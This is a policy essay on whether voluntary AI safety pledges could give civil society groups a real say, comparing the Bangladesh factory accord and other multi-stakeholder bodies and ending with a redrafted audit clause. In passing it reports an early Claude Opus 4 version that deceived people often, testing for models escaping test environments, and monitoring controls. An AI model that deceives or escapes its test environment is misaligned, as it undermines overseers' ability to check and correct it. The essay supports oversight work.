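In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had inspected some of the factories inside for Western clothing brands, but no one acted on the building's condition as a result. Within weeks of the collapse, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

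The unions were parties to the contract, with the same standing as the companies. They held half the seats on the committee that ran it, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Engineers who worked for the accord, not for the factories or any one brand, inspected more than 1,600 factories. They published their findings and a repair schedule for each one. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Workers could report dangers confidentially.

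A union that thought a brand had broken the contract could take the dispute to the committee and then to arbitration, and courts would enforce the arbitrators' decision. In 2016 the two federations brought cases against two brands, alleging that the brands had not made suppliers fix dangerous buildings quickly enough. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay more than $2 million, most of it for repairs.

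By 2020, when a Bangladeshi council took over the inspections, factories had completed about 90% of the repairs identified in the first inspections. The unions' contribution is hard to judge because a rival scheme without unions as parties reported a similar repair rate. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had set up that scheme after refusing to sign the accord. Both schemes had engineers, published inspections and the buying power of large brands. But the rival scheme might have been weaker, or might not have existed, if the companies hadn't needed a response to the accord.

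The contract also had narrow aims. It covered fire, electrical and structural safety, where an engineer can say whether a staircase is wide enough or a column can bear its load. The science of testing whether an AI model will try to escape its test environment is much less settled, so an arbitrator would find it harder to decide whether a company had done enough. It would be easier to decide whether the company ran a promised test or published a report on time.

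### What a review of forty bodies found

MSI Integrity reviewed 40 bodies, including the GNI and the FSC, after a decade of research that began at Harvard Law School. It concluded that such bodies have failed to hold companies to account for human rights abuses or to get redress for victims, though it found them useful for learning, building trust and trying out ideas. It wanted governments to treat the existence of such a body as a sign that regulation was missing.

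Civil society's participation changed less than its supporters had hoped. Groups that wanted reform usually needed a majority or a consensus, so they had to persuade companies to accept stricter rules for themselves. Meetings and technical documents used up the groups' small budgets, and anyone opposed to a change could wait for them to run out of time or money.

The bodies were also weak at finding and exposing violations. Most required no unannounced inspections. Only half of those that monitored their members published the reports online. Nearly a third had no complaints procedure, and only 7 of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints. In the previous five years, 5 of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect.

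If few bodies measure their effects, as that last figure suggests, there is little evidence either way on whether they work. Most of the 40 deal with farming, mining or consumer goods, and the GNI was the only one specific to technology. The complaints about access and resources apply most readily to AI, because they closely match what Access Now reported from the Partnership on AI and what campaigners said about the European code.

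MSI Integrity thought more highly of worker-designed schemes with legally enforceable standards. The Bangladesh accord, which was not one of the 40, is close to that model.

### Which features gave outsiders influence

Outsiders' power over companies depends little on how many seats they hold. Companies had half the places on the governing bodies of the Partnership on AI, the GNI and the Bangladesh accord, but only the accord let outsiders make a company pay for repairs.

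| Body | What outsiders help decide | What the public sees | What can happen to a company that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership on AI | The Partnership's own strategy | Guidance and progress reports | Nothing binding |
| Global Network Initiative | Whether a company has met its obligations | A summary of each assessment | An adverse finding by the board |
| Forest Stewardship Council | The standards themselves | Summaries of forest inspections | Loss of the label |
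| Bangladesh accord | How to run the inspections and settle disputes | Inspection reports and repair plans for each factory | Arbitration that courts will enforce |

Outside groups did best when they could act without the companies' consent. WWF could file its complaint and the unions could bring their cases, but a rights group in the GNI has to persuade other directors before the board will find against a company. The companies facing WWF and the unions also stood to lose either a label that retailers wanted or money. A company that leaves the Partnership on AI loses little except some goodwill.

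Publication helped people who had no seat. A worker in Dhaka or a journalist in London could look up a factory and see which repairs were late. The GNI's directors may know just as much about a company, but the public can't check their conclusions.

Timing also mattered. Brands signed the Bangladesh accord while the deaths at Rana Plaza were still in the news, and technology companies negotiated the GNI after the scandals in China. The break-in at Hugging Face put similar pressure on AI companies in 2026, but they responded with an agreement between themselves and the president.

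The unions had two advantages that civil society groups in AI mostly lack. They represented the people in danger, and those people worked inside the factories and could see the cracks in the walls. Chatbot users are scattered across the world, have no common organisation and can't see what happens inside AI companies. Employees can, and some at OpenAI reportedly warned about security months before the break-in. A civil society group that could hear from employees in confidence would know much more about what to ask an auditor.

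## Can the pledges be extended? The argument premise by premise

The case for giving civil society a part in the pledges, and for opening the testing of models to outsiders, rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders would notice things that companies and the auditors they choose miss.
2. Companies can give outsiders enough access without spreading dangerous or secret information.
3. Companies would agree to this, and would go on agreeing when it became inconvenient.
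4. It would change decisions about releasing models.
5. It would not take the place of a law.

If the fourth premise is false, extending the pledges could still do some good by helping the public learn more about AI companies. But if the fifth is false, extending them could leave the public worse off, because a better pledge would have taken the place of a law.

The first premise is well supported for expert testers. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, found a poorly supported claim and some misbehaviour that the company had missed. A union or consumer group probably wouldn't find such faults, but it might raise subjects that companies overlook, such as pay for the people who label training data.

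Decent evidence supports the second premise too. SecureBio already works with virus research too sensitive to publish, and METR reported on risks inside four companies and noted any important cuts to its report. The main exception is information that a government wants to keep secret, which a civil society representative might never see.

### Whether companies would agree, and go on agreeing

By signing the White House accord, six companies accepted in principle that an outsider should check their controls. But Basu calls the text "deliberately light-touch", and a more demanding one would probably attract fewer signatures. Amazon didn't sign, although Jeff Bezos was at the White House lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It isn't clear whether anyone asked Amazon to sign.

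Some companies have accepted parts of what an extended pledge would require. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Google lets the board of the Global Network Initiative, half of whose members come from outside the companies, vote on its human rights record. None of the shared AI pledges gives outsiders as much say as that vote does.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubts that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" will put safety ahead of profit. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Investors might even favour outside audits, given that Anthropic warns them in its prospectus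 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Getting companies to keep agreeing is harder. Anthropic made a promise to pause and dropped it less than three years later. A multi-year contract would stop a company from leaving as soon as an audit went badly, but the company would still decide whether to renew.

The US government could also be an obstacle. By September the administration still hadn't published the framework for the voluntary early-access system that Trump had ordered in June. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation put online, advocates asked him to release it. If the government keeps its dealings with a company confidential, the company may not be free to tell an auditor about them.

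A few companies would probably agree to publish more and let outsiders look at more. Companies are much less likely to give civil society a vote unless a customer, an investor or a legislator asks for it.

### Whether it would change a release

The evidence for the fourth premise is weak. In June 2026, government action led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily and OpenAI to alter a third, but the government had export controls, and civil society has nothing comparable. OpenAI halted a rollout in September on its own judgement.

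The nearest case involving an outside tester came in May 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, inside the company or outside it, because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic published that advice in its system card and released a later version in which it believed it had mostly fixed the problem. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, so it is hard to say how much Apollo's advice mattered. Still, ignoring the advice would have been embarrassing once Anthropic had decided to publish it.

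More information will change a decision only if the people making it lacked that information or have to answer for what they do with it. Austin quotes Altman saying that, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI thinks the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. An executive with that view could read an alarming audit, believe all of it and release the model anyway. That view is reasonable for many everyday risks, since people accept some deaths in return for cars. But outsiders who weigh the risks differently could agree with the executive on the facts and still oppose the release, so they would need some power over the decision.

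Timing is another problem. A company that releases a model every two months would release about six between annual audits, most of them without new audit findings. An audit would be more useful for improving the controls that apply to every model, such as the barriers around a test environment.

Companies may also worry more about the president than about an auditor. Austin reports that in the weeks before the accord, Trump threatened them with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. He presumably didn't mean a company that takes three extra weeks to fix a fault, but a cautious lawyer might not want to risk even that delay.

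### Pledges used against laws, and pledges that became laws

The clearest case of a politician using a pledge to resist legislation came on the day of the accord, when House Speaker Mike Johnson pushed back on calls to regulate AI and didn't commit to writing any bill. According to Roll Call, he instead talked up an industry "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review. Vice President Vance likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

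On the same day, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. The bill would have gone much further than the accord:

| Subject | Warner's bill | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards | A safety board in the Commerce Department sets enforceable ones | The companies meet to establish their own |
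| Access before release | The board gets new models at least 45 days ahead | No set period |
| Incident reports | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security | No duty to report to the government |

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the accord killed the bill. Cruz objected before the White House published the accord, and none of his reported reasons mentioned it. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, wanted a role for "independent judges", and argued that federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws. That same morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a bipartisan bill had already stalled. Cruz says he is still working on his own catastrophic risk bill with colleagues from both parties, and *Warner vows to keep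 pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner hasn't given up either.

These events may still understate the problem, because nobody keeps a record of bills that legislators didn't write because a pledge seemed good enough. Johnson's opinion also matters more than most because, as speaker, he largely controls which bills reach the House floor. One bill this could affect is the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill in committee since 23 July. If the bill never gets a vote and Johnson gives the accord as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that a pledge had replaced a law.

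Pledges have also led to binding rules. Three months after the first companies made the 2023 White House commitments, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026, as quoted by the news site NOTUS, specifies that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though Congress could still create one.

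California provides the best example of a pledge that became law. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener defended an earlier bill, SB 1047, by arguing that the largest companies had already promised to do the safety testing it asked for. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments, but they opposed the bill. It also contained duties they hadn't promised, such as being able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, whose central duty, to publish a safety framework, closely resembles the Seoul promise. According to the law's findings, leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough.

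The Seoul pledge made the duty easier to pass into law, because companies could hardly call it unworkable after accepting it themselves. But the law also lets each company write its own framework, which was one of the pledge's main weaknesses. A legislature that turns a pledge into law may get only what companies were already willing to offer.

### Four views of what a pledge is for

Disagreement about pledges is mostly about the last two premises. Supporters of self-regulation think companies know the most about their models and can act quickly. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The signatories also say they have their own reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned", and the accord commits companies to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with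 customers and the public". Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono approvingly described the accord as a path "toward a self-regulation standard".

They are right that pledges can be agreed faster than laws take effect. The talks on the Dumfries House Principles took about two months, by LaCasse's account, while the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce the Act's duties on frontier developers until August 2026. But negotiators can finish quickly if they leave out hard questions, such as who counts as an independent auditor. A company's knowledge of its model is a good reason to have it run the tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone whether the results are good enough.

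Others see a pledge as a first step towards a law. Mark Zuckerberg said of the accord that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and its text leaves room for legislation. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, gave a fuller version of the argument. He wants to bring the industry together, find out which "self-imposed regs" companies think they can work under, and perhaps build a certification scheme on them. On this view, a pledge is an easy way to test safety checks before requiring them by law. After a year of audits, Congress would know which checks had found real problems. But Congress can learn this only if companies publish something, and the accord doesn't require them to. It also doesn't set a date for deciding whether to write the steps into law.

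Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only liability, regulation and an end to the AI race will work. He told NPR that the costs of developers' unsafe decisions are "borne by the American people". That is the best argument against relying on pledges. If a model helps to shut down a hospital's computers, a published audit doesn't compensate the hospital, but liability would make the developer take such losses into account. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants compulsory testing and plans a bill on the liability of AI firms.

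A person can think that self-regulation isn't enough for AI and still want better pledges. Bill Gates has said it isn't enough, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has criticised it too, according to Stan. Pledges can also help liability work. Duball points out that it is hard to assess who is liable without concrete rules, and courts often look at an industry's customary precautions when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers let an outside auditor check their test environments, a developer that didn't would find that choice harder to defend after an accident.

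The last group worries about what happens to the outsiders who take part. Austin calls the companies' planned standards authority "no more democratic than the retaliatory federal dysfunction it's responding to". Adding a rights group to such a body could make it look more democratic without changing who decides. The companies would gain a respected name, legislators would feel less pressure to act, and the rights group would find it awkward to criticise a body it had joined. Access Now's year in the Partnership on AI makes this fear reasonable.

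A group can limit the danger by setting conditions before it joins. It could insist on the right to publish a dissent, agree to serve for only a year at first, and say what would make it leave. It could also announce when it joins that it still wants a law, which would make it harder to use its seat as an argument against one.

### The audit promise rewritten

With a published summary, a civil society seat, a complaint route and a deadline, the accord's promise of an outside auditor might read:

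> Within six months of signing, Company A will appoint an independent external auditor to assess at least once a year whether its controls, monitoring and detection are well designed and work in practice. A panel of three will choose the auditor: a director from Company A's independent board committee, a representative elected by civil society groups that take no money from AI companies, and a technical expert chosen by the other two. Within 60 days of finishing each audit, the auditor will publish a summary of what it examined, what it found and what it could not see. Company A may remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but may not change the conclusions. Anyone, including an employee, may complain to the panel that Company A has broken this promise, and the panel will publish a reasoned answer within 60 days. If Company A misses a deadline, it will announce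 this within seven days.

| Addition | Who bears the cost | Who would resist | Could it work without a statute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published summary | The company, mostly through bad publicity if the audit goes badly | Its lawyers and security staff | Yes |
| Civil society seat | The company, which loses some control, and the groups, which give up staff time | Company directors and some rights groups | Yes, for as long as the company stays |
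| Complaint route | The company, and any employee who complains and suffers for it | Managers and lawyers | Partly |
| Deadline | Companies that have not yet looked for an auditor | The same companies | Yes |

The summary would take little work to write once the audit was finished. Lawyers would worry more that anyone suing Company A could quote a finding that its controls were weak. A legislature could limit how courts use such summaries, but a company needn't wait for that. Security staff could reasonably worry that a summary would help attackers, but the right to remove details should mostly address this.

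Neither Company A nor civil society could impose an auditor alone, since each has one vote and both must agree on the expert. If they couldn't agree, they could each name two people and draw lots. The representative would need paid time to read long technical documents, and the signatories could fund this through a foundation so that no company paid her directly. Directors would probably object that choosing an auditor is their job, so the panel could choose from firms the directors had already judged competent.

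The complaint route would help people inside the company the most, but it is also the addition that most needs legal support. The panel could ask Company A for records and report a refusal in its published answer, but it couldn't force the company to hand them over or compensate anyone. An employee might also lose her job for complaining. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, and a wider law could protect the rest. The panel could require some evidence before it investigates, to avoid wasting time on complaints that are really about something else.

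A deadline is the least burdensome addition to a pledge, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has met it. Six months is tight because few organisations know how to audit an AI company. But a limited audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe takes between a few weeks and a few months, so a company that started promptly could have one under way in time.

None of these additions would let anyone stop a release. Company A could promise not to release a more capable model while a serious finding remained unfixed. It would resist this addition most, because a rival could use the delay to overtake it and only a statute could impose the same rule on every rival.

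Anthropic or OpenAI could adopt the rest of the clause without waiting for the other signatories, which would also avoid most of the antitrust questions that a joint agreement raises. Legislators could then examine the company's first few summaries before deciding whether to make such audits compulsory.
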